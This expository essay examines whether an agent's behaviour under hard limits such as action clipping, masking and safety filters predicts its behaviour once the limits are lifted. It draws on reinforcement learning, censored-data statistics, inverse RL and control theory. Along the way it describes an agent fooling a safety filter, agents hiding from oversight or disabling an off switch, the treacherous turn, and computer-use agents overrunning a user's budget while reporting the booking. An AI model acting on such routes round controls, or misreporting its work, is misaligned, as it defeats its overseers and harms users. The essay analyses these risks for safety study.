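# Whether behaviour learned under a hard bound predicts behaviour after the bound is lifted

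## Hard bounds, and the claim that they hide preferences

A hard bound is an external limit that holds no matter what the agent tries to do. For example, suppose a controller sets the power of an electric motor by sending it a number, and a line of code between them replaces any number above 10 with 10. The controller learned its task under this limit, and the motor has never received more than 10 in a year of service. The question is what the controller will do after an engineer raises the limit to 100.

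It may carry on as before, because the task never called for more than 10. It may go straight to 100. Or it may send 60 and burn out the motor, because it never had a chance to learn that 60 is too much. The year's record of what reached the motor is consistent with all three outcomes.

Almost all physical systems have hard bounds because of their hardware, according to *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021). Such bounds also matter in AI safety because developers test systems under tight restrictions and later loosen them. A long-standing worry is that good behaviour under these restrictions can hide a preference for something else, and that this preference will appear suddenly once the restrictions are lifted.

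### How a hard bound works

The controller in the example could be trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. At each step the software, called the agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy, often a neural network, is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Saying that an agent "prefers" 100 to 10 means only that it would choose 100 if both were available, which doesn't require it to have feelings about either.

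Under a hard bound, each step involves a proposed action, which the policy chooses, and an executed action, which is what happens after the bound is applied. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, formalised this distinction by adding a function to the standard model of reinforcement learning. The function gives the probability of each executed action, given the policy and the current state. Without a bound, the executed action is the one the policy chose.

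The line of code in front of the motor clips the policy's proposed actions, which means it replaces any action outside the bound with a permitted one, usually the nearest. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, write this as clip(u, α, β) = max(min(u, β), α), where u is the proposed action and α and β are the lowest and highest permitted values. With limits of 0 and 10, a proposal of 7 stays 7, while 12 and 100 both become 10. The reward and the next state depend only on the clipped value, so proposals of 12 and 100 receive the same reward. To the policy, clipping is equivalent to a weak motor, so *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats it as part of the environment.

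An action mask, another kind of hard bound, sets the probability of forbidden actions to practically zero before the agent's action is drawn. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes masking as preemptive because the agent never outputs an unsafe action. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the mask then rescales the probabilities of the permitted actions so that they add up to one again. If a policy puts 60% on a forbidden action and 30% and 10% on two permitted ones, the mask changes the permitted actions' probabilities to 75% and 25%. Someone reading the log of executed actions would see the agent mostly take the first permitted action and sometimes the second, and couldn't tell that the policy had put 60% on the forbidden one.

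A shield or safety filter checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used one on a small drone. Their filter uses a model of the drone to predict whether a proposed control input would break a constraint now or later, and if so, finds the smallest correction that avoids it.

A hard bound can also cap resources. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses a wrapper around the environment to remove any option that would exceed the agent's remaining budget. The agent observes how much budget remains, whereas the motor controller need not receive any information about its limit. Every method tested with the wrapper, including the baselines, recorded zero budget violations because the wrapper makes them impossible.

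A bound binds when the agent would act differently without it. Counting blocked proposals can miss this, because the agent may never propose what the bound blocks. A shopper with 10 pounds who never asks the price of a 100-pound coat might still buy it if they had more money. Conversely, if the best setting for a motor is 7 and its controller always proposes 7, a limit of 10 has no effect.

Lifting a bound includes relaxing, removing or circumventing it. The engineer relaxes the limit if she raises it from 10 to 100, and removes it if she deletes the line of code. The agent circumvents it by finding a way round, for instance through a second input to the motor that the code does not check. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent, training behind a learned filter, came to produce inputs that fooled the filter. They also point to a slower route, in which an agent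 steers towards situations where the bound constrains it less, by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance.

### Penalties, written rules and trained refusals

A penalty leaves the forbidden action available but deducts points for taking it. Suppose a controller earns 1 point for each unit of motor power and loses a flat 50 points for any setting above 10. A setting of 100 then nets 50 points, compared with 10 for obeying the limit, so a controller that maximises its score will exceed the limit. Raising the penalty to 200 keeps the controller at 10, but only until a setting above 210 becomes possible.

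The general result is similar. According to *CSPO* (2026), a problem with a smooth penalty typically becomes equivalent to the constrained problem only as the penalty's weight goes to infinity. A finite weight is enough only for special penalty shapes and under further conditions. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building limits into the architecture of AI agents, gives a small counterexample to the idea that a large enough penalty always works. In it, the tempting action breaks the rule with only a low probability, so even a large penalty is modest in expectation, and the best policy still chooses that action. Raising the penalty further and further makes the reward signal numerically hard to learn from.

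A designer can impose the same requirement through the reward or as a hard bound. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and cooling control, compares three methods. The first gives violations a fixed weight in the reward. The second raises that weight for as long as the average violation in training exceeds a threshold, which constrains the average but still allows single steps to break the requirement. The third, the only hard bound of the three, leaves the reward unchanged and corrects each action before it takes effect, moving it into the set of actions that a model predicts will meet the requirement.

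If a controller stays at or below 10 when it could exceed 10 for a 50-point penalty, an observer can infer that it passed over an available option, but the same behaviour doesn't support that inference when a clip makes exceeding 10 impossible.

The literature does not always use "hard" in this sense. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images in game-like worlds, an agent that breaks a hard constraint suffers a drastic setback. In one game, any contact with lava ends the episode. In another, an agent that exceeds its carrying capacity drops all its weapons and has to start collecting again. The agent can still touch the lava or overload itself, so in the terms used here these are very severe penalties.

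Learned restraint is different again, because it is part of the agent. A language model can decline to help with a break-in without any outside component stopping it, because training has taught it to refuse. That training stays with the model wherever it is used. Many deployed systems combine a model trained to refuse with a filter on its output, and switching off the filter doesn't remove the trained refusals.

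Written instructions are not hard bounds, since they work only if an agent reads and follows them. *SEAM* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate a computer for a user. Agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash exceeded the user's stated budget in 61.0% of runs in one configuration and 38.5% in another. In more than half of those runs, the agent mentioned the limit in its closing message and reported the booking anyway. The paper raises the possibility that agents sometimes judged the budget to be flexible, but a hard bound would have prevented them from acting on that judgement.

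Instructions can also work very well. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents under pressure to reach a goal, with an unauthorised shortcut within reach. When the statement of the agent's limits had degraded in the material available to it, 62% of runs ended in a violation. When the original statement stayed intact and everything else was the same, none did, although the agents could still have taken the shortcut. A hard bound would also have produced 0% by closing the shortcut, but that figure would have given no information about the agents.

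### The claim in five premises

The idea that constraint hides character goes back at least to Plato's *The Republic*, where Glaucon argues that people act justly only because they lack the power to be unjust. He proposes giving that power to the just and the unjust alike and watching where desire leads them. His example is the shepherd Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon predicts that a just man with such a ring would do the same. The ring lifts something closer to a penalty than a hard bound, since the shepherd could always have attacked the king but lacked a way to get away with it.

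The modern version concerns machines. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers test an AI in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the world. The results look better and better, so they let it out, and it turns on them without warning. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The AI may have behaved well strategically while it was weak, but the turn can also happen without any deceit at the start. For example, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might give helpful answers and earn money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more reliably.

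Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, expresses the second route in symbols. Let U be what the agent's choices maximise and V what its designers value. The option with the highest U is also good by V when the set of options is narrow, but bad by V when the set is wider, even though U has not changed. The article adds that a fix made during development may block one expression of a tendency without removing the tendency, which then appears in another form when the options widen.

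Both accounts conflate two ways an agent's options can widen, which are that the agent becomes more capable or that its limits loosen. In the motor controller example, only the limits change. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the corresponding design goal, which is to give AIs motivations that prevent rogue behaviour even when it could succeed.

Applied to hard bounds, the claim breaks down into five premises.

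1. Behaviour under the bound does not show what the agent would do beyond it. A year of 10s at the motor is what one would see from a controller for which 10 is ideal, and also from one for which 100 is.
2. The agent has a disposition concerning what lies beyond. There is a fact about which of 10 and 100 it would choose, though the choice has never come up.
3. Training under the bound has left that disposition in place. It may date from before the bound, or follow from a goal that extends to new cases, such as turning the motor as fast as possible. Either way, training has not reshaped it to stop at 10.
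4. After lifting, the agent can find and carry out the new option. Something has to lead it to a larger number, whether knowledge that the limit has moved, a proposal it was already making, or further trial and error, and it has to be competent enough to use what it finds.
5. The change is abrupt.

A concealed preference is a disposition, not shown in the agent's executed actions, to choose something beyond the bound. According to the second and third premises, the agent has such a disposition, and the first premise explains why nobody has seen it. The first premise is much weaker on its own, because it is only a claim that evidence is missing, and one can accept it while rejecting everything after it.

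An agent's response curve plots the action it chooses against the level of the bound. A jump is a break in that curve, where a tiny loosening of the bound produces a large change in behaviour. A controller that goes from 10 to 100 on the day its limit does has changed abruptly, but its response curve may have no jump. It may simply use everything it is allowed, and would have gone to 11 had the limit gone to 11. In that case its response curve is a straight line, and an engineer who raised the limit one unit at a time would have seen what was coming. With a jump at 40, she could raise the limit to 39 and see no change, then raise it to 40 and see a large one.

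### What else might happen

Several other expectations are compatible with the same clean record. One is that the agent never formed a preference about what lies beyond the bound. Its goal may be fully met at 7, or it may have no settled disposition. In the latter case, the controller's network will still return some number once the limit is 100, as it will for any input, but that number would be a by-product of how training happened to set its weights. This view denies the second premise.

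The agent may instead have adapted to the limit and learned to restrain itself. Whether this happens may depend on how it learned. Langlois and Everitt found that some learning algorithms produce policies that act as though the bound did not exist, while others adjust to it. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) tested for adaptation by blocking unsafe actions throughout training, then turning the blocking off for the evaluation to see whether the policy itself had learned the rule. If adaptation is the normal result, the third premise fails.

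An agent may also do badly after the bound is lifted because it depended on the bound and never learned to avoid what the bound prevented. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent trained behind a safety filter may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it. The controller that sends 60 and wrecks the motor could be such a case. To an onlooker, this would look the same as a concealed preference, since the system behaved for a year and did damage on its first day without the bound. But this controller gains nothing from sending 60, and it would stop if it could learn from the accident.

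Finally, someone might accept the first four premises and still expect the change to be gradual. The preference would then be real, but an engineer could find it by loosening the limit a little at a time.

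## What behaviour at the bound reveals

The first premise, that behaviour under a hard bound does not show what an agent would do beyond it, can be checked with four simple agents. Each picks a number x, which a hard bound keeps between 0 and 10. Each agent has a utility function, a formula that scores every value of x, and it picks the permitted value with the highest score.

- Agent A has utility −(x − 10.5)², so its ideal is 10.5.
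- Agent B has utility x, so more is always better.
- Agent C's utility is the larger of 6 − |x − 6| and 40 − |x − 50|. Its graph has a small peak of height 6 at x = 6 and a much taller peak of height 40 at x = 50.
- Agent D has utility 6 − |x − 6|, which has only the small peak.

With the cap at 10, A and B both choose 10, although A would be satisfied with 10.5 and B would always want more. C and D both choose 6. C appears satisfied with 6 because it could choose up to 10, but it would much prefer 50.

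C and D make the same choice because they assign the same utility to every permitted value. Between 0 and 10, 40 − |x − 50| equals x − 10, which is never above zero, while 6 − |x − 6| is never below zero, so the taller peak has no effect on C's utility. An engineer who looked for problems by listing the agents that choose the maximum permitted value would pick out A, which is nearly satisfied, and miss C.

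### The push against the bound

The usual measure of how hard an agent presses against a bound is the Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, which is the rate at which the agent's best attainable utility rises as the bound loosens slightly. It comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best choice under a constraint. For a choice x capped at 10 and a multiplier λ, they require that λ is never negative and that λ(10 − x) = 0. λ is therefore zero if the agent stops short of the cap. If the agent stops at the cap, λ equals the slope of its utility there.

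A's utility has slope 21 − 2x, which is 1 at the cap of 10, while B's has slope 1 everywhere. The shadow price is therefore 1 for both, so even how strongly they push against the cap doesn't distinguish them. Raising the cap to 10.1 would add nearly the same utility for each, 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, but removing it would add only 0.25 for A and an unlimited amount for B. The shadow price is the slope at the cap and doesn't indicate how far that slope continues.

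C and D both have a shadow price of zero because neither reaches the cap. Yet removing the cap would raise C's utility from 6 to 40. In optimisation, a constraint is "active" only when the solution lies on it, so the cap is inactive for C. It still binds in the sense used here, because C would act differently without it.

### Censored data

Statisticians would call a log of clipped actions censored data. If the upper bound is 10, an entry of 7 means 7, but an entry of 10 may mean 10 or anything higher. James Tobin published the classic treatment of such data in *Econometrica* in 1958. Amemiya writes in *Tobit Models* that Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which cannot fall below zero. A textbook appendix, *Limited Dependent Variables*, gives the example of car purchases in a given year, where buyers spend varying amounts and everyone else spends exactly $0. Ordinary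 regression on censored data usually gives estimates that don't converge on the true values, however large the sample.

Tobin's model, now called the Tobit model, assumes a hidden value behind each observation. For a capped controller, this is the setting it would have chosen without the cap. The model assumes that the hidden values follow a normal distribution, whose centre can depend on other measured factors. It treats an observation below the cap as the hidden value itself, and one at the cap only as evidence that the hidden value was 10 or more. The statistician then finds the centre and spread that make the whole data set most probable.

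Suppose a motor controller's settings vary with the load, the median is 8, and 30% of the settings sit at the cap of 10. If the settings would be normally distributed without the cap, 10 is 0.524 standard deviations above the median, because 30% of a normal distribution lies above that point. One standard deviation is then about 3.8, and the 95th percentile without the cap is about 14.3. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, gives 16.1 from the same median and the same share at the cap. A distribution that is normal up to 10 and has its remaining 30% at exactly 100 fits the recorded settings just as well as the normal one, and its 95th percentile is 100. More data collected under the cap can test the assumed shape only below 10.

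The log is even less informative when an agent is always at the cap. If every entry is 10, as it would be for A or B, raising the assumed centre always makes the log more probable, so the method has no finite best estimate.

C causes a different problem. Under the Tobit model, an agent with an ideal beyond the cap gets as close to it as possible, so any value below the cap is the agent's real ideal. C's ideal is 50, but it stays at 6 because moving up to 10 would cut its utility from 6 to 2. The model would therefore estimate C's ideal as 6.

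### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour over many steps. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found that a key difficulty is how many there are. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, since it makes every policy equally good. They suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which adds an assumption in order to reach an answer.

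Some of this ambiguity is harmless. B would make the same choice under every cap whether its utility were x or 2x + 3, so an observer can predict its choices without knowing which formula is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) build their analysis on this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group rewards that would produce identical data, then check whether all the rewards in a group imply the same answer to the observer's question. Here, that question is what the agent will do after the bound is lifted.

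One of their results applies directly to hard bounds. They consider an observer with unlimited recordings of an agent that usually takes good actions and takes bad ones less often the worse they are. Even these recordings do not constrain the reward for transitions the agent cannot reach. If a bound keeps the agent out of some region, the observer therefore cannot tell how much the agent would value being there. The observer also cannot rule out potential shaping, which adds reward for entering a state and subtracts reward for leaving it in a way that keeps the agent's best actions the same.

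Skalse and colleagues show that when an agent always acts optimally, the rewards in states it could reach but avoids can vary greatly, but they cannot be high enough to make going there worthwhile. C's choice of 6 is therefore evidence about 9, which it could have chosen, but not about 50.

Lifting a clip also changes what an agent's actions do, since a proposal of 100 no longer has the same effect as one of 10. Skalse and colleagues consider moving a learned reward to an environment where some actions have different effects. They prove that, for a broad class of data, an observer cannot rule out any values for those actions in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, so it doesn't cover simpler kinds of reward. They add that if the two environments let the agent reach very different states, the learned reward in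 the new one will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in biases. Similarly, the statistician's estimate of 14.3 depended on assuming a normal curve.

In the smallest example in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023), an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. It also gains something from keeping its choices random, so without a constraint it would take the better action about 88% of the time. A constraint limits this to 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the constraint would conclude that the better action is worth about 1.1 more than the other, but one who does know can conclude only that it is worth at least 1.1 more, because raising its reward from 2 to 200 wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

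They also prove that, under certain conditions, a constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained one that is penalised for whatever the constraint limits. For example, if A's cap is replaced with a penalty equal to its shadow price of 1 per unit, its best choice is still 10. The equivalence fails for B, because the same penalty makes its utility zero everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any value. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring a unique best choice. Where the equivalence holds, an observer who ignores the bound can explain the behaviour perfectly with a reward that includes the penalty, but will then make wrong predictions once the bound is gone.

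Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a simulated grid of 36 cells. The demonstrator earned rewards in two of the cells and could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas, with later steps counting for less. They gave the learning algorithms the demonstrator's exact long-run behaviour, so the errors did not come from a shortage of data. One algorithm ignored the constraint and could assign a reward to any cell. They used the reward it learned to predict how the demonstrator would divide its time. On a scale where the largest possible error is 2, the error was 0.0093 with the constraint in force and 0.28, or 30 times as large, with the constraint lifted. An algorithm that took the constraint into account had much smaller errors, but they still rose from about 0.000002 to 0.021.

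### Telling "cannot" from "does not want"

Other research takes the reward as known and infers the constraints. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. A car on a given road never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit. If an observer knows the driver wants to arrive quickly, the absence of speeds above 100 km/h is evidence of a limit.

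The earlier example of an action mask, in which the policy put 60% probability on a forbidden action, shows how strong such evidence can be. Someone who knew the agent's reward would expect to see that action often, so after 20 choices without it, the log is about 90 million times more probable if the action is forbidden than if it is allowed. Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything the agent has done. Taken literally, this would forbid everything the agent has not done, so they add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the fit no longer improves much.

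The method cannot find a constraint that does not affect behaviour. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agents were heading for the bottom-right corner and would hardly ever have made that move. D's behaviour does not reveal the cap of 10 either.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle, but missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. But they had first learned what the volunteers were trying to do from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, and no such recordings exist for an agent that has always been behind a bound.

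Later methods often need the same information in advance. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also works from a given model of the task without the constraints, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Scobee and Sastry's approach assumes known rewards. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use a learned model of the system to generate behaviour that is similar to the demonstrator's but would have earned a higher reward. They treat this behaviour as probably forbidden, since the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it. They also assume a known reward in their main setting.

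This reasoning fails if the assumed reward is wrong. Suppose an observer believes that D's utility is x, but D actually likes 6 best. When D chooses 6, the observer wrongly infers a cap at 6, because D would otherwise have been expected to choose a higher value. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks, which should make this mistake less likely, because an option that agents avoid whatever their task is more likely to be off limits than merely unattractive.

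All these methods find where the bound is. An engineer who set the bound herself already knows that and wants to know the preference instead.

### What adds information

Records of proposed actions can distinguish agents whose executed actions are the same. If the agents don't take the clip into account, A proposes 10.5, B proposes the largest number it can output and C proposes 50. Anyone who can log proposals, as testers of AI systems often can, will see the difference. But any proposal of 10 or more is executed as 10, so if an agent takes the clip into account, the number it proposes need not reflect what it prefers. C, for example, would propose 6, because it prefers 6 to the 10 it would get by proposing 50.

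Varying the agent's environment can reveal more about its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the true reward is unidentifiable in a single fixed environment, but that an observer who can freely change where each action leads can recover it as fully as theory allows, with a small number of experiments. For agents whose choices are partly random, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for this.

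The two-environment results assume that the observer knows the agents' policies, but recordings show a policy only in states the agent can reach. If every version of the bound closes off the same region, comparing recordings from those versions won't show what the agent would do there.

Tightening a bound is usually safer than loosening it, and it gives useful information about A and B. A's shadow price is 5 with a cap of 8, 3 with a cap of 9 and 1 with a cap of 10, while B's is 1 at all three caps. An engineer could measure these prices by charging the agent a fee per unit, in the same units as its utility, and finding the fee at which it starts to choose values below the cap. If the trend in A's price continues past 10, the price reaches zero at 10.5, so A is nearly satisfied at 10. No fee or lower cap would distinguish C from D, because the two agents score every permitted value identically.

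Anyone who assumes that the trend continues is assuming something about the structure of the goal. If the engineer knows that A's utility is quadratic, she can work out the whole function from its values at any three permitted points. If she knows that D's utility has a single peak, she can conclude that D is content at 6.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state a general condition under which such knowledge identifies the reward exactly. Roughly, no two candidate rewards may differ only by potential shaping, a penalty on whatever the constraint limits, or a combination of the two. In their grid, it was enough to know that only the 20 cells along the edge could carry a reward. An algorithm that used this fact and accounted for the constraint had an error of about 0.0000001 after the constraint was lifted, compared with 0.021 for the one that allowed rewards anywhere. An algorithm that used the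 same fact but ignored the constraint had an error of 0.24.

Such knowledge has to come from something other than behaviour under the bound. The engineer could not test D between 0 and 10 to confirm that its utility has a single peak, because C's utility also has a single peak in that range.

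## When lifting a bound produces a jump

The fifth premise, that behaviour changes abruptly after the bound is lifted, depends on the shape of the agent's response curve. The table shows what each of the four agents from the previous section chooses as the cap on x rises from 10 to 100.

| Cap | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 | 10.5 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
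| 16 | 10.5 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 18 | 10.5 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 100 | 50 | 6 |

B follows the cap all the way, A stops at 10.5 and D stays at 6. C also stays at 6 until the cap passes 16, then jumps to the cap and follows it up to 50. Moving to the cap would give C a utility of 5 when the cap is 15 and 7 when it is 17, compared with 6 at its small peak. At exactly 16 the two options tie, and C is assumed to stay at 6 in the table.

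An engineer who raises the cap from 10 to 12, then 14, then 16 learns that A's choice stops at 10.5 and B's keeps increasing. These steps don't reveal C's preference for 50, because C and D make the same choice each time, but C's choice triples when she raises the cap to 18.

If she had raised the cap from 10 to 100 in one step, B would have moved by 90 and C by 44, even though only C's response curve has a jump. When the cap rises by just 0.1, B moves by 0.1, but C moves by at least 10 as the cap passes 16, however small the step. Loosening a bound in stages, as when a shield is gradually removed, therefore gives warning of B's behaviour but not of C's.

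C's jump also depends on how highly it values what the bound permits. If its small peak were 20 high instead of 6, C would stay at 6 until the cap passed 30, then jump by 24 instead of 10. In this example, a higher value within the bound makes the jump later and larger.

Many policies choose partly at random, which smooths out a jump. Suppose C picks each value with a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the value's utility, so it favours better options but sometimes takes worse ones. C's utility starts climbing at x = 11 towards the tall peak. C would choose a value above 11 about 0.6% of the time with a cap of 12, 6% with a cap of 14, 33% with a cap of 16 and 79% with a cap of 18. An equally random version of D would go above 11 only about 0.3% of the time with a cap of 14, so a few hundred choices at that cap would probably be enough to tell them apart. If C were less random, its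 percentage would rise more steeply with the cap, and the engineer would get less warning.

### Conditions for a continuous response

The maximum theorem, which the mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959, gives conditions under which an agent's best choice changes continuously with the bound. The agent's utility must be continuous, and the permitted options must form a closed and bounded set that changes gradually with the bound, so that a slight loosening adds only options close to ones the agent already had. Under these conditions, the agent's best attainable utility changes continuously. If there is also only one best option at every level of the bound, the choice itself does too.

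A strictly concave utility guarantees a single best option, as long as the permitted range has no gaps. The graph of such a utility lies above the straight line between any two of its points, so its slope keeps falling. A's utility is strictly concave. B's and D's are made up of straight lines, so they aren't, but both agents still have a single best option under every cap.

C fails the requirement of a single best option. Its utility has no breaks, and its permitted range grows smoothly with the cap. But its utility decreases between 6 and 11 and then rises again, so at a cap of 16 it has two best options, 6 and 16, which are far apart.

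Since C meets the other conditions, its best attainable utility doesn't jump. It stays at 6 until the cap reaches 16, then rises by 1 for each unit added to the cap. When the cap goes from 16 to 16.1, C's choice moves by 10.1 but its utility rises by only 0.1. An engineer who monitored only C's score would see almost no change in it when C's behaviour changed most.

The shadow price, which measures what a slight loosening is worth to the agent, has the same limitation. It is accurate for small changes, but if the cap rises from 10 to 12, it predicts a gain of 2 for A. A gains only 0.25, because it stops at 10.5.

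C's shadow price stays at zero until the jump because it depends only on utility near the current choice, while the jump depends on how that choice compares with an option much further away.

### Options that exist only past a threshold

A jump can also occur because the available options change abruptly. The shopper in the earlier example has 10 pounds and would like a coat that costs 100. Raising their budget to 99 pounds lets them buy more small things, but no part of the coat, which only becomes an option at 100 pounds. If they value the coat far more than anything cheaper, both their purchases and their satisfaction jump at that point.

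This jump is easier to anticipate than C's. Someone who knows the coat's price knows where the shopper's behaviour might change, even without knowing whether the shopper likes coats. Predicting C's jump at 16 required knowing C's utility function.

Greater capability can open up options in the same way, because an agent can't use a strategy it can't find or carry out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what its designer values. They compare it with a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained neural network. A humanoid robot running an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value to the designer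 falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the best average result an uninformed policy can achieve.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy reward based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the reward alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a code change accepted, so it is unlikely to do serious harm until it becomes competent.

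A limited agent can therefore produce good results even if a more capable agent with the same objective would produce catastrophic ones. But the change need not be abrupt, since results could get worse gradually as capability grows.

### Stored state and integrator windup

An agent can also jump because of something it accumulated while the bound was in force. The standard example in control engineering is an integrating controller, which adds up its error over time and bases its output on the total. The error is the gap between the target and the measured value, such as a car's set speed and its actual speed. Engineers like this method because if the system settles, it settles with zero error, as Åström and Murray (2020) show in *Feedback Systems*. They cite a survey of more than 11,000 industrial controllers in which 97% used PID control, which combines an integral term with terms for the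 present error and the expected future error.

Suppose the controller's output equals its accumulated error, and a hard bound caps the output at 10. If the error is 2 for 10 seconds, the proposed output reaches 10 after five seconds and 20 after ten, while the executed output stops at 10. If an engineer then removes the cap, the executed output jumps from 10 to 20. Control engineers call the build-up past the cap integrator windup.

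The size of the jump depends on how long the bound held the output down, so the jump isn't evidence of a preference for 20. With the same error, the controller would have proposed 12 after six seconds and 40 after 20 seconds. C's choice, by contrast, depends only on the current cap.

The controller may also overshoot more than one that has never been clipped. Suppose an output of 12 keeps the system on target. Without a cap, the output would have passed 10 after five seconds, and the extra output would have started to reduce the error, so less error would have accumulated. The clipped controller's output starts at 20 when the cap is lifted and falls only while the error is negative, which means the system has passed its target. With an error of −2, the output takes four seconds to fall to 12.

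Windup can cause overshoot even if the bound stays in place. Åström and Murray simulate a car with its cruise control set to 20 metres per second. Five seconds in, the car reaches a 6-degree hill, which is steep enough to slow it down even with the throttle fully open. The car gets back to its set speed at 25 seconds, but by then the accumulated error is so large that the controller keeps the throttle fully open. The car goes well over its set speed and doesn't settle until about 40 seconds. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes windup as routine in robotics, where sudden large changes in target and load are common.

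Anti-windup methods prevent the build-up. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) traces one of the earliest, back-calculation, to 1967. Back-calculation multiplies the gap between the proposed and executed outputs by a constant called the gain, then subtracts the result from what the controller is adding up. When the bound isn't clipping the output, the gap is zero and the correction has no effect.

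In the example with an error of 2 and a cap of 10, a gain of 2 stops the build-up at a proposed output of 11, where 2 × (proposed output − 10) equals 2. Removing the cap then produces a jump of 1 instead of 10. A gain of 20 would reduce the jump to 0.1, but Åström and Murray warn that if the gain is too large, measurement noise can reset the accumulated total when it shouldn't.

*Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) provides code that runs the same controller up the same hill with gains of 0 and 2. The large overshoot disappears with a gain of 2.

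The same correction makes it safer to hand control back to a machine. While an operator sets the output by hand, the value the controller computes has no effect, so the operator acts as a hard bound that permits only one action. In Åström and Murray's design, the controller receives the operator's setting and adjusts its accumulated total until the value it computes matches that setting. The output then doesn't jump when the operator switches back to automatic control.

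Other controllers store an estimate of the system's condition instead of a running total, and clipping can make that estimate wrong too. If the controller proposes 20 and the bound reduces it to 10, an estimator that receives 20 will overestimate the effect. Åström and Murray solve this by giving the estimator the clipped value.

Windup is easier to detect than C's preference for 50 because it appears in a log of proposed actions. The engineer could also prevent the jump by resetting the accumulated total before removing the cap.

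### Sharp changes as agents become more capable

The classic experiments on abrupt change in learning agents varied the agents' capability instead of a bound. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on proxy rewards and then scored them on the true reward, which measured what the designer wanted. The researchers tested nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

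In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped sharply at a certain size as the agents switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. In the fifth case, the true reward fell without a sharp change. Larger networks reduced the diabetic patient's health risk but gave more insulin, which raised the cost of treatment.

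One of the phase transitions involved self-driving cars joining a highway. The designer wanted a short average journey time, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge so that the far greater number of cars on the highway could keep moving. This raised the average speed but also increased the average journey time, because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

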